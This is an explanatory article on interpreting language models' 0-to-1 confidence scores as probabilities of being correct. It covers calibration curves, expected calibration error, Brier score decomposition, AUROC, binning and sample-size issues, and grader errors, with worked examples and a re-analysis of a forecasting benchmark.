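# How to read a 0-to-1 confidence score as the probability that a language model's answer is correct

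## What does a score between 0 and 1 claim about an answer?

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that software attaches to an answer. Answers from language models often come with one. For example, a document-reading tool might print 0.93 beside the total it found on an invoice, and a chatbot might write 0.7 when asked how sure it is. Developers produce these scores in several different ways, but most readers take every score as the probability that the answer is correct. That reading is right only if the scores match how often the answers are correct, which someone has to check against graded answers.

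To state the condition, call the score S and the outcome Y, with Y = 1 if the answer is correct and Y = 0 if it is wrong. The scores have the property of *calibration* if, for every value s that occurs,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula means that among all answers with score s, a fraction s is correct. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for models that answer mathematics questions. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on weather forecasters and laboratory volunteers, had already applied the same definition to people.

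### Frequencies and odds

Under perfect calibration, about 30 of every 100 answers with a score of 0.3 are correct, and about 90 of every 100 with a score of 0.9. The exact counts vary by chance, so 21 to 39 correct answers would be unremarkable in the first group, as would 84 to 96 in the second.

A score s can also be converted to odds with the formula s / (1 − s). A score of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7 that the answer is correct, 0.5 means even odds, and 0.9 means 9 to 1. Odds are useful near the top of the scale, where a small change in score can mean a large change in odds. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the number of correct answers for each wrong one from 9 to 99.

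Both readings concern a group of answers. A wrong answer scored 0.7 doesn't show that the score was bad, because 30 of every 100 answers with that score should be wrong. Lichtenstein and colleagues contrast that case with a judge who assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements of which only 25 are true, where the scores are clearly wrong. A single answer can prove a score wrong only if the score is exactly 1 and the answer is wrong, or the score is exactly 0 and the answer is correct.

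A probability for a single event leaves open which group of events it refers to, and people interpret it in different ways. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that on 3 out of 10 days with conditions like today's, at least a little rain falls the next day. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that reading, but in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens the most popular reading was that it will rain for 30% of the time. Gigerenzer and colleagues propose naming the reference class, the set of cases over which one would count. A confidence score of 0.3 shown on its own leaves that class unstated. The class would be something like "answers that this system gives to questions of this kind and scores at 0.3".

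### The calibration curve, base accuracy and discrimination

Checking calibration requires many answers whose correctness is known. The usual method is still the one described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, which is to group answers with similar scores, calculate the share correct in each group, and plot that share against the group's average score. The result is a calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram in machine learning. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal.

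Suppose a system scores 100 answers at 0.3, and 30 are correct; 100 at 0.5, and 45 are correct; and 100 at 0.9, and 75 are correct. On a plot of the share of correct answers against the score, the first point lies on the diagonal, the second just under it and the third well under it. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, because the scores are higher than the share of correct answers. Points above it show underconfidence. A system can be overconfident in one part of the range and underconfident in another, which the single label "overconfident" would hide.

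In this example, 150 of the 300 answers are correct, so the base accuracy, meaning the share of all answers that are correct, is 50%. A reader who knows only the base accuracy would give every answer a probability of 0.5. The scores are useful to the extent that they move this estimate up for correct answers and down for incorrect ones.

Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, whatever their absolute level. It is distinct from calibration, and a system can have either without the other. A system that gave all 300 answers a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but its scores would be useless for picking out the correct answers. If it instead gave every correct answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50, it would have perfect discrimination, but anyone who read the scores as probabilities would be badly misled.

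In the football forecasting benchmark *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven model versions gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and in the same replies reported an overall confidence in the forecast. Averaged over the seven versions, the outcome probabilities roughly matched how often those outcomes occurred, with deviations in several ranges. The overall confidence ranked forecasts well, but it was not a calibrated probability of being right. From the least to the most confident group of forecasts, the share whose favoured outcome came true rose from 49.8% to 73.1%. Models used the confidence scale differently, so the benchmark compared only relative confidence within each model version and test condition.

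A model can be accurate without being well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and collected each model's stated confidence, the score it writes out as text. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

The word "calibration" has a second use in research. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), a study of 20 models, uses it for the ranking of outcomes, which is called discrimination above. A model that is "well calibrated" by that definition may give correct answers a score of 0.51 and wrong ones 0.50.

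### Other quantities on the same scale

The formula needs a definite event, "this answer is correct", and plenty of numbers between 0 and 1 refer to something else.

The most readily available score is the probability of generating the text. A model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and combining these probabilities measures how expected the wording of the whole answer was. A correct answer that could be phrased in twenty ways may have a low probability in each phrasing. A model can also be almost certain to generate a wrong answer after an earlier mistake, such as when it makes an error in the third line of a calculation and then copies the faulty result to the end. Ma and colleagues make this point about mathematical answers, which is why they distinguish the likelihood of the text from confidence in the answer.

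Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how far an answer's token probability can be from its probability of being correct. They took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B-Instruct) on four question sets. They kept each answer and its grade fixed and changed only the text in front of the answer. The answers' token probability averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Since the answers were the same in both cases, at least one of these averages cannot be their probability of being correct. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the scores were lower than the share of correct answers in 18 after the bare question, and higher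 in all 20 after the original prompt. Changing the prompt also changed how the answers ranked, so the two sets of scores differ by more than a change of scale.

A confidence score can also be confused with the share of a long answer that is right. If a biography makes ten factual claims and nine are true, the share correct is 0.9, but the whole answer is not correct, so Y = 0. If each of the ten claims independently has a 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. Reading a 30% chance of rain as rain over 30% of the region is the same mistake. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one remedy, which is to split a long response into factual claims and give each its own score. Each claim then has its own Y, and the formula applies to it.

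A quality grade can also be a number between 0 and 1, but it measures merit rather than the probability that an answer is correct. If a grader gives an essay 0.8 for clarity and completeness, there may be no sense in which 80 out of 100 such essays are "correct". The score can't be read as a probability of correctness until someone defines which replies count as correct. Ma and colleagues study only mathematics because correctness in open-ended dialogue can be ambiguous and depend on the task.

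Some scores between 0 and 1 are rescaled measurements. One method in the same study switches off random parts of the network, measures how much the model's predictions for the answer tokens then disagree, and uses a fixed decreasing function to convert the disagreement into a score between 0 and 1. Many other decreasing functions would also give results in this range, but each would turn the same disagreement into a different score. The scores may rank answers well, but finding out whether answers scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time requires grading answers.

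A subtler mistake is to confuse the probability that a particular answer is correct with the probability that the model will answer the question correctly. These can differ because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use *response calibration* for matching scores to the probability for a particular answer, and *capability calibration* for matching them to the probability for the question. The capability target for a question x is the expected accuracy μ(x), the share of correct answers the model would give if it answered x infinitely many times. They estimated it from 100 answers per question.

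Say that a model, asked for the birthplace of a minor painter, names the right town 70 times in 100 and a wrong town 30 times. Its capability on this question is 0.7. A score of 0.7 is then perfect as a description of the model and the question, and it attaches equally to the right town and to the wrong one. A perfect score for the answer in hand would be 1 for the right town and 0 for the other. Yang and colleagues express the difference with the Brier score, the average squared distance between score and outcome:

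capability error = average response error − variance of correctness.

With a score of 0.7 in the example, the capability error is zero. The response error is 0.3² for each of the 70 correct answers and 0.7² for each of the 30 wrong ones, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The variance of correctness is also 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3), so the equation balances.

A perfect capability score also passes the test that opened this section. If we gave every question its true μ(x), drew one answer to each and plotted the calibration curve, the curve would lie on the diagonal, because among questions with μ = 0.7 a random answer is correct 70% of the time. But the score can't distinguish a good answer from a bad answer to the same question, which someone looking at one answer would usually want to know.

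Treating the correctness of one answer as the model's capability, meaning its probability of answering the question correctly, also causes errors. Yang and colleagues found that trivia questions Olmo-3-7B-Instruct got wrong on a single sampled answer had capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence about whether the model would succeed on another try. They also predicted whether Qwen3-8B would solve each of a set of mathematics problems at least once in k attempts. The mean squared error grew from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for 64 when they used only the correctness of a single answer, but stayed at or below 0.0005 when they used the true capability.

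The timing of a score helps show whether it can describe an answer or only the question. A score produced before the model writes anything can only describe the question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models, distinguishes three such signals: a stated probability, which the model reports after answering; P(True), the probability the model assigns to the option that a given answer is correct; and P(IK), the probability it assigns, before answering, to the option that it knows the answer. The study treats P(True) and P(IK) as probabilities of being correct only after recalibration on graded questions.

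The last possibility is that the score is the probability that a proposition is true. "Will the bill pass this month?" can be answered with the probability that the bill passes. A model that answers "no" and gives the bill a 0.2 chance of passing should, to be consistent, have a confidence of 0.8 in its answer. Ferrell (1995), in *A model for realism of confidence judgments*, separates "probability-true" questions, about a given statement, from "probability-correct" questions, about the respondent's own choice. He notes that respondents can read some wordings either way. The two probabilities are equal when the answer is "yes" and add up to 1 when it is "no". Someone who mistakes the 0.2 for the model's confidence in its answer is off by 0.6, and can't detect the mistake from the number alone.

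### What a blind guess is worth

The lowest sensible score for a chosen answer depends on the number of options. On a test with four options, someone who picks at random is right a quarter of the time, so a calibrated score for a blind guess is 0.25. A lower score would be inconsistent with the respondent's choice. If the chosen option had only a 0.2 chance of being correct, the other three would share 0.8, so at least one of them would have a chance above 0.26 and the respondent should have picked it. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the general rule that confidence in the best of k options must be at least 1/k. For a yes/no question the minimum is 0.5, which expresses complete ignorance.

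An open question, such as "What is absinthe?", has no list of options, and an answer's score can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If no two possible answers can both be right, their probabilities still add up to 1, but there may be a great many of them. For example, a model naming the author of an obscure pamphlet might give one candidate 0.3 and spread the remaining 0.7 over fifty others, none above 0.05. The first candidate is then at least six times as likely as any other, but still more likely to be wrong than right. On a four-option test, 0.3 would be barely above the 0.25 of a blind guess. So the score alone does not show how well the model did with what it had.

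A score of 0.3 on an open question also doesn't show how the remaining probability is distributed. In the pamphlet case it is scattered over many answers. In another case a single rival might hold 0.6, and then the model has given an answer that it rates as less likely than the rival. The score gives what Hu and colleagues call *confidence*, the probability that a specific answer is correct, but not what they call *uncertainty*, which is how widely belief spreads over all possible answers.

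The sharing rule follows from logic, but nothing built into stated confidence enforces it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) collected a main answer and ten alternatives to each question, then added up the model's confidence in all eleven, for a maximum possible total of 11. Totals tended to be higher on questions the model had answered wrongly, so a score of 0.8 for one answer may mean little if the model would also give high scores to the alternatives.

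### A test of forecasts in which the score changed its meaning

A benchmark called KalshiBench shows how much damage an unclear event can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) had five models forecast the answers to 300 yes/no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people trade contracts on real-world outcomes. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting (XHigh), DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and Kimi-K2. All the questions closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff of any of the models. Nel reported that all five were overconfident, GPT-5.2 most of all. In the published calibration table, GPT-5.2's scores above 0.9 correspond to an accuracy of only 33.7%, which would be worse than tossing a coin.

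The prompt asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence that the answer is "yes", which is a probability-true question. The next line said that if the model was 70% confident, it should be correct about 70% of the time. That wording fits a probability-correct question, so a model could easily have answered either one.

GPT-5.2 seems to have followed the second. It answered "no" 231 times (153 correctly and 78 incorrectly), yet only one of its 300 scores fell below 0.5. If the scores were probabilities of "yes", then in at least 230 cases it answered "no" while rating "yes" at least as likely. The scores would also have favored the wrong outcome most of the time, since only 40% of the outcomes were "yes", but GPT-5.2's answers were right 65.3% of the time. The simplest explanation is that it was scoring its own answer, whether that was "yes" or "no".

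The "accuracy" column of the calibration table, meanwhile, appears to count something other than correct answers. Multiplying each group's accuracy by its size recovers the counts behind it. For GPT-5.2, from the lowest group with more than one score to the highest:

18 + 24 + 20 + 24 + 35 = 121.

GPT-5.2 gave 196 correct answers, whereas 121 is the number of questions whose outcome was "yes" (43 that it called correctly and 78 that it missed). The same sum for Claude Opus 4.5 is also 121, although Claude answered 208 questions correctly. So the column holds the share of "yes" outcomes, which is the right comparison for a score for "yes" but not for a score for the model's own answer.

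For GPT-5.2 the difference is large. Its scores average 79.8%, but the outcomes were "yes" 40.3% of the time. That gap of 39.5 points is the published expected calibration error of 0.395, which averages the gap between score and accuracy over groups of similar scores. Another of Nel's tables allows the same comparison for the model's own answers. The average confidence there is 80.1% and 65.3% of answers were correct, a gap of 14.8 points. The average is slightly higher because, as the arithmetic implies, scores below 0.5 are converted in that table, so 0.03 for "yes" counts as 0.97 for "no". For scores above 0.9, 27.7% of answers in that table were wrong, so about 72% were right, compared with 34% in the calibration table.

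Subtracting the low scores from 1 gives the confidence in the model's own answer under either reading of the prompt, as long as the model assigned that answer a probability above 0.5. The own-answer gap can therefore be calculated for all five models.

| Model | "No" answers | Scores below 0.5 | Published calibration error | Average confidence in own answer | Correct answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
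| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

Claude gave 177 low scores and 191 "no" answers, which suggests that it mostly followed the prompt. The other four models mostly or partly did not, so the published ranking compares one kind of event for Claude with a mixture of events for the rest. The gaps in the last column are a cruder measure than the published errors. Overconfidence in one part of the range can cancel underconfidence in another, so the true error on this reading may be larger than the gap. Still, Claude stays first and GPT-5.2 is no longer last. This removes much of the support for Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning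 damages calibration, which relied heavily on GPT-5.2's extreme result.

The finding that four of the five models forecast worse than a constant forecast equal to the rate of "yes" also needs another look. GPT-5.2's published Brier score is 0.433, much worse than the constant forecast's 0.24. If the confidence scores are taken to refer to the model's own answers, its Brier score is about 0.25, estimated from the group averages, which is only slightly worse than the constant forecast.

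GPT-5.2 was still overconfident after the correction. Its scores above 0.9 averaged about 0.96, but only about 72% of those answers were right. Its scores also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, averaging 76.9% on wrong answers and, by subtraction, about 82% on right ones.

All of this is inferred from published totals, and the models' raw replies would show whether it is correct. A fault in the analysis could conceivably have flipped GPT-5.2's scores, though the same analysis left Claude with 177 scores below 0.5. In January 2026, the submission record for Nel's paper listed only the original version of 17 December 2025, with no correction.

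## How is the match between scores and accuracy measured?

Researchers measure the match in several ways, which we can compare using an invented set of 100 answers from a system that uses only two scores. The system gives 60 answers a score of 0.9, and 45 of them are correct. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.3, and 14 of them are correct.

The calibration curve for this system has two points. At a score of 0.9, the share of correct answers is 45/60 = 0.75, well below the diagonal. At 0.3, it is 14/40 = 0.35, slightly above the diagonal. The system is overconfident at the high score and perhaps slightly underconfident at the low one.

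Weather forecasters were compiling tables of this kind by 1920, according to *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024). In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) sorted 85 rain forecasts into five groups and found that it rained after only half of those that put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

A curve alone doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so some diagrams include the counts. These matter because, as Brier warned, the usefulness of forecasts depends on how often the forecaster uses each value, and the extreme values are generally the most useful. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, the curve is thicker where scores are more common, histograms along the bottom show the scores of correct and wrong answers separately, and a cross marks the average score and average accuracy. For the 100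 answers, the cross would mark an average score of 0.66 and an average accuracy of 0.59.

### Expected calibration error and the signed gap

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average gap between score and accuracy over the groups, or *bins*, weighted by their size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|.

For the 100 answers, with one bin for each score:

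ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.35 − 0.3| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11.

The vertical bars remove the sign, so an ECE of 0.11 could come from scores that are too high, too low or both. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the signed gap, the average score minus the base accuracy. Here it is 0.66 − 0.59 = +0.07, so the model is overconfident overall. The signed gap is smaller than the ECE because the underconfidence at 0.3 cancels part of the overconfidence at 0.9.

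Neither number measures discrimination. Since 59 of the 100 answers are correct, giving every answer a score of 0.59 would bring both numbers to zero, but a constant score is useless for deciding which answers to check. Dawid makes the same point in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) about a forecaster who gives the long-term frequency of rain as the forecast every day.

### The Brier score and its three parts

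For the Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, lower is better. The 100 answers fall into four kinds:

- 45 correct answers scored 0.9 contribute 45 × 0.1² = 0.45
- 15 wrong answers scored 0.9 contribute 15 × 0.9² = 12.15
- 14 correct answers scored 0.3 contribute 14 × 0.7² = 6.86
- 26 wrong answers scored 0.3 contribute 26 × 0.3² = 2.34

The total is 21.8, so the Brier score is 0.218. More than half of it comes from the 15 confident mistakes.

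Brier's original formula also adds the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles the score for yes/no events. Scores then range from 0 to 2, and the same answers would score 0.436. Most papers on language models leave out the second term, so a score from an older source may need to be halved before it is compared with theirs.

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the score into three parts:

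Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easy way to derive the parts by scoring two other sets of numbers on the same answers. The first set replaces each score with the accuracy of its group, so 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.3 becomes 0.35, and has a Brier score of 0.2035. The second gives every answer the base accuracy, 0.59, and has a Brier score of 0.2419.

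*Calibration error* is how much the system's average squared error would fall if its scores were corrected, 0.2180 − 0.2035 = 0.0145. It equals the weighted average of the squared distances from the diagonal, 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.05². Its square root, 0.12, can be compared with the ECE of 0.11, which averages the distances without squaring them.

*Resolution* measures how much the corrected scores improve on the constant: 0.2419 − 0.2035 = 0.0384. It grows as the groups' accuracies move away from the base accuracy, and it is zero if every group has the same accuracy.

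*Uncertainty* is the Brier score of the constant, 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.2419. It depends only on the base accuracy and is highest when half the answers are correct. (The word has nothing to do here with how widely a model's belief spreads over possible answers.)

Together they give 0.0145 − 0.0384 + 0.2419 = 0.2180. The original scores are worse calibrated than the constant 0.59 but have a better Brier score, because their resolution exceeds their calibration error.

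The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores from different question sets. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random on four-option questions and giving every guess a confidence of 0.25. That is lower than the 0.218 in the example, even though random guesses have no resolution. The guesser's score is lower only because about 75% of its answers are wrong, which lowers the uncertainty term.

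Siegert also notes that if an analyst puts scores that take many different values into bins and uses each bin's average score, the three parts add up to the Brier score of those averages. This usually differs a little from the Brier score of the original scores.

### AUROC, the measure of discrimination

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. The curve plots the share of correct answers that score above a threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, for every threshold. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, give an equivalent definition that is easier to use: the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that the scores don't separate correct answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that every correct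 answer scores higher than every wrong one.

With 59 correct answers and 41 wrong ones, there are 59 × 41 = 2,419 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 45 × 26 = 1,170 of them and the lower score in 14 × 15 = 210. The other 1,039 are ties. So

AUROC = (1,170 + 1,039 / 2) / 2,419 ≈ 0.70.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.75 and 0.35, or to 0.002 and 0.001, leaves it at 0.70. The table compares the original scores with three alternatives for the same 100 answers, using a separate bin for each score.

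| Scores given to the 100 answers | ECE | Signed gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3, as above | 0.11 | +0.07 | 0.218 | 0.70 |
| 0.59 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.242 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 and 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.204 | 0.70 |
| 0.51 if correct, 0.50 if wrong | 0.49 | −0.08 | 0.244 | 1.00 |

The last row has perfect discrimination and the worst Brier score. Unlike ECE and AUROC, the Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. It also rewards a system for reporting its actual probability estimate. But a single Brier score doesn't show whether calibration or discrimination is the problem, so it is best read along with AUROC and the curve.

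### How the choice of bins changes ECE

The example has only two scores, so each can have its own bin. Token probabilities can take almost any value, so an analyst has to decide how to group them. Analysts usually use ten or fifteen bins of equal width.

Bins can hide errors. Putting all 100 answers into a single bin would lower ECE from 0.11 to 0.07, because the errors at 0.9 and 0.3 would partly cancel. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, sampling noise aside, grouping scores can never raise the measured error and may lower it drastically. They demonstrated this on VGG16, an image classifier, after recalibrating its scores. With 15 bins, the root-mean-square version of the error was about 0.02 on 25,000 test images, but finer bins showed that the real error was at least twice as high.

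The position of the edges matters too. The last row of the table has scores of 0.51 and 0.50. With ten bins of equal width, both scores fall into the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 if a score on an edge goes into the upper bin, and ECE is 0.08. If a score on an edge goes into the lower bin, the two scores fall into different bins, and ECE is 0.49. The rule isn't always clear in papers. The formula in Michael and colleagues puts a score on an edge into the lower bin, while their plots put it into the upper one, with an extra bin for scores of exactly 1.

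Using too many bins makes ECE less reliable, because each bin holds fewer answers and its accuracy varies more by chance. ECE counts these chance deviations as error, whether accuracy falls above or below the average score. If a perfectly calibrated system gave 100 answers scores spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE would still average about 0.10. With 1,000 answers, it would average about 0.03. In the two-score example, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.04, so the 0.11 can't all be attributed to miscalibration.

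Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from meteorology for squared errors. It subtracts a × (1 − a) / (n − 1) from each bin's squared gap, where a is the bin's accuracy and n is the number of answers in it. This lowers the calibration error in the example from 0.0145 to 0.0103. In the 0.3 bin, the correction is larger than the squared gap, so the bin's contribution becomes negative. This suggests that a gap of 0.05 is no bigger than chance would typically produce in 40 answers.

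### When most scores share two or three values

Another problem with stated confidence is that models tend to give the same few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on three question sets. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers.

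When a model uses only a few scores, most bins are empty or nearly empty, and ECE depends almost entirely on the gap between score and accuracy at those few values. ECE is then sensitive to how hard the questions are. A model that always writes 0.9 has an ECE of zero on a set where it gets 90% right and 0.3 on a set where it gets 60% right, even though it produces scores the same way on both. The low ECE on the first set shows only that 0.9 happened to match the model's accuracy on those questions.

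The curve has the same weakness, since a line drawn from 0 to 1 may have only two or three well-tested points. Giving each common score its own bin and printing the counts at least makes this visible. AUROC doesn't use bins, but it has many ties when many answers get the same score. In the two-score example, 43% of the pairs are ties.

### What kernel smoothing changes

Smoothed calibration error replaces the bins with a sliding average. To estimate the accuracy at a score s, it uses all the answers but gives more weight to those with scores close to s:

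estimated accuracy at s = Σ K(s, sᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(s, sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the score of answer i, yᵢ is its outcome (1 or 0), and K is a bell-shaped weight that shrinks with distance. Błasiok and Nakkiran's version of the error, smECE, applies the same weights to the differences yᵢ − sᵢ, averages them at each point of the scale, and adds up the absolute values of the results.

Because smECE has no bin edges, tiny changes in scores no longer make it jump. It is about 0.08 for the scores 0.51 and 0.50, and it would hardly change if all the scores were 0.505. For the original scores of 0.9 and 0.3, it is still about 0.11 because the two groups are too far apart to affect each other.

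Błasiok and Nakkiran also prove that if smECE is 0.08, the scores can be made perfectly calibrated by moving them by no more than 0.08 on average. Here, that means changing both 0.51 and 0.50 to 0.59. By design, smECE ignores fine distinctions between scores. It treats 0.51 and 0.50 as almost the same, even though someone who knew that 0.51 always meant "correct" could use the scores perfectly.

The width of the bell still matters. Błasiok and Nakkiran set it automatically, in proportion to the calibration error being reported, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses a fixed width of 0.05 for its curves. Smoothing also can't make up for missing data, because where there are few scores, the curve mostly reflects answers with scores elsewhere on the scale.

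### How many graded answers does a bin need?

Suppose a bin holds 20 answers and 14 are correct. The observed accuracy is 70%, but the true rate, meaning the share that would be correct among many more answers of the same kind, could be quite different. A standard way to find the plausible range is to keep every rate p for which the observed 0.7 lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.7 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 20).

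The 95% Wilson interval here runs from about 48% to 85%, so scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would all be compatible with the data.

A more familiar formula calculates the standard error from the observed 70% and gives 50% to 90%. It works badly in small samples and when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If all 20 answers were correct, it would give a range of 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem, when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points.

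In the 100-answer example, the interval for the answers scored 0.9 runs from 63% to 84%. This excludes 90%, so the overconfidence is probably real. The interval for the answers scored 0.3 runs from 22% to 50%, which includes 30%, so the apparent underconfidence may be due to chance.

How many answers would it take to discover that a score of 0.9 really means 0.8? Allow a 5% risk of a false alarm if the true rate is 0.9, and require an 80% chance of noticing if it is 0.8. The usual approximation is

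n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 86.

Checking whether answers scored 0.9 are correct 90% of the time, rather than 80%, takes 86 graded answers with that score. If only one answer in ten gets that score, someone has to grade about 860. Telling 90% from 85% would take about 316 answers with that score, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Comparing two groups of answers takes more because both vary by chance. If answers scored 0.9 are correct 90% of the time and answers scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, showing that the first group is more accurate takes about 200 answers from each.

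All these figures rest on the assumption that the answers are independent. Ten answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than one answer to each of ten different questions.

### Wrong answer keys and unreliable graders

So far we have assumed that the grades are correct. If they aren't, the whole curve shifts, and adding more answers won't correct it.

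Errors in the answer key can make a perfectly calibrated system look overconfident. Suppose 5% of the key's entries are wrong. Correct answers to those questions will be marked wrong, while wrong answers will rarely match the key's wrong entries. Of the answers that the system scores at 0.99, only about 94% would be marked correct. The odds of a correct answer would appear to be about 16 to 1 instead of 99 to 1.

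Automatic graders make both kinds of mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the effect on measured accuracy. If a grader accepts a share q₁ of the correct answers and rejects a share q₀ of the wrong ones, then on average

measured accuracy = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true accuracy + (1 − q₀).

The same formula applies to each bin of a calibration curve if the grader's error rates don't vary with the score. The table applies two imperfect graders to the 100 answers. The strict one has the error rates of exact match, which accepts an answer only if its text matches an entry on a reference list. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. The lenient one, an example from Lee and colleagues, accepts 30% of wrong answers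 and rejects 10% of correct ones.

| Grader | Measured accuracy at 0.9 | Measured accuracy at 0.3 | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Strict | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Lenient | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

The strict grader lowers the whole curve and nearly triples the ECE. The 0.3 group, which was slightly underconfident, now looks overconfident. The lenient grader flattens the curve. It leaves an accuracy of 0.75 unchanged, because its two kinds of mistake cancel out there, but it makes the low-score groups look very underconfident.

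If q₁ and q₀ are known, the formula can be reversed:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

For the lenient grader's 0.51, this gives the correct value, (0.51 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.35. But dividing by 0.6 magnifies the sampling error. For those 40 answers, the standard error is 0.13, compared with about 0.08 with perfect grades. That doesn't include any error in q₁ and q₀, which have to be estimated from a sample graded by people. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that using one correction for several models can make the worse model look better if the grader is more reliable on one model's answers than on another's. Using one correction for every score carries a similar risk when the grader's mistakes cluster at one end of the scale.

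Grading errors can also reverse a comparison between two sets of scores. Feng and colleagues show that each error shifts the difference in Brier scores in proportion to the gap between the two scores for that answer. Marking a correct answer as wrong always favours the lower score. In the 100-answer example, the original scores beat a constant score of 0.59 by 0.024. Each time the grader marks a correct answer scored 0.9 as wrong, this lead shrinks by 2 × (0.9 − 0.59) / 100 = 0.0062, so four such errors would put the constant score ahead.

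Feng and colleagues saw a reversal of this kind with answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed Qwen3-8B. They used exact match to choose among the models' stated confidence, versions of it recalibrated on exact-match grades, and a constant. On 141 new answers, the chosen scores had a Brier score 0.239 better than the stated confidence when answers were graded by exact match, but 0.103 worse when humans graded them. A repeat with 255 new questions found a difference in the same direction, but it was only 0.017, which could be chance.

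Grading errors also lower AUROC, and Ilia and Aziz found that they lower it most for the best confidence scores. They compared seven ways of producing confidence scores for answers from two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. When they replaced human grades with grades from poor automatic graders, the method that was actually best often ranked only fourth to sixth.

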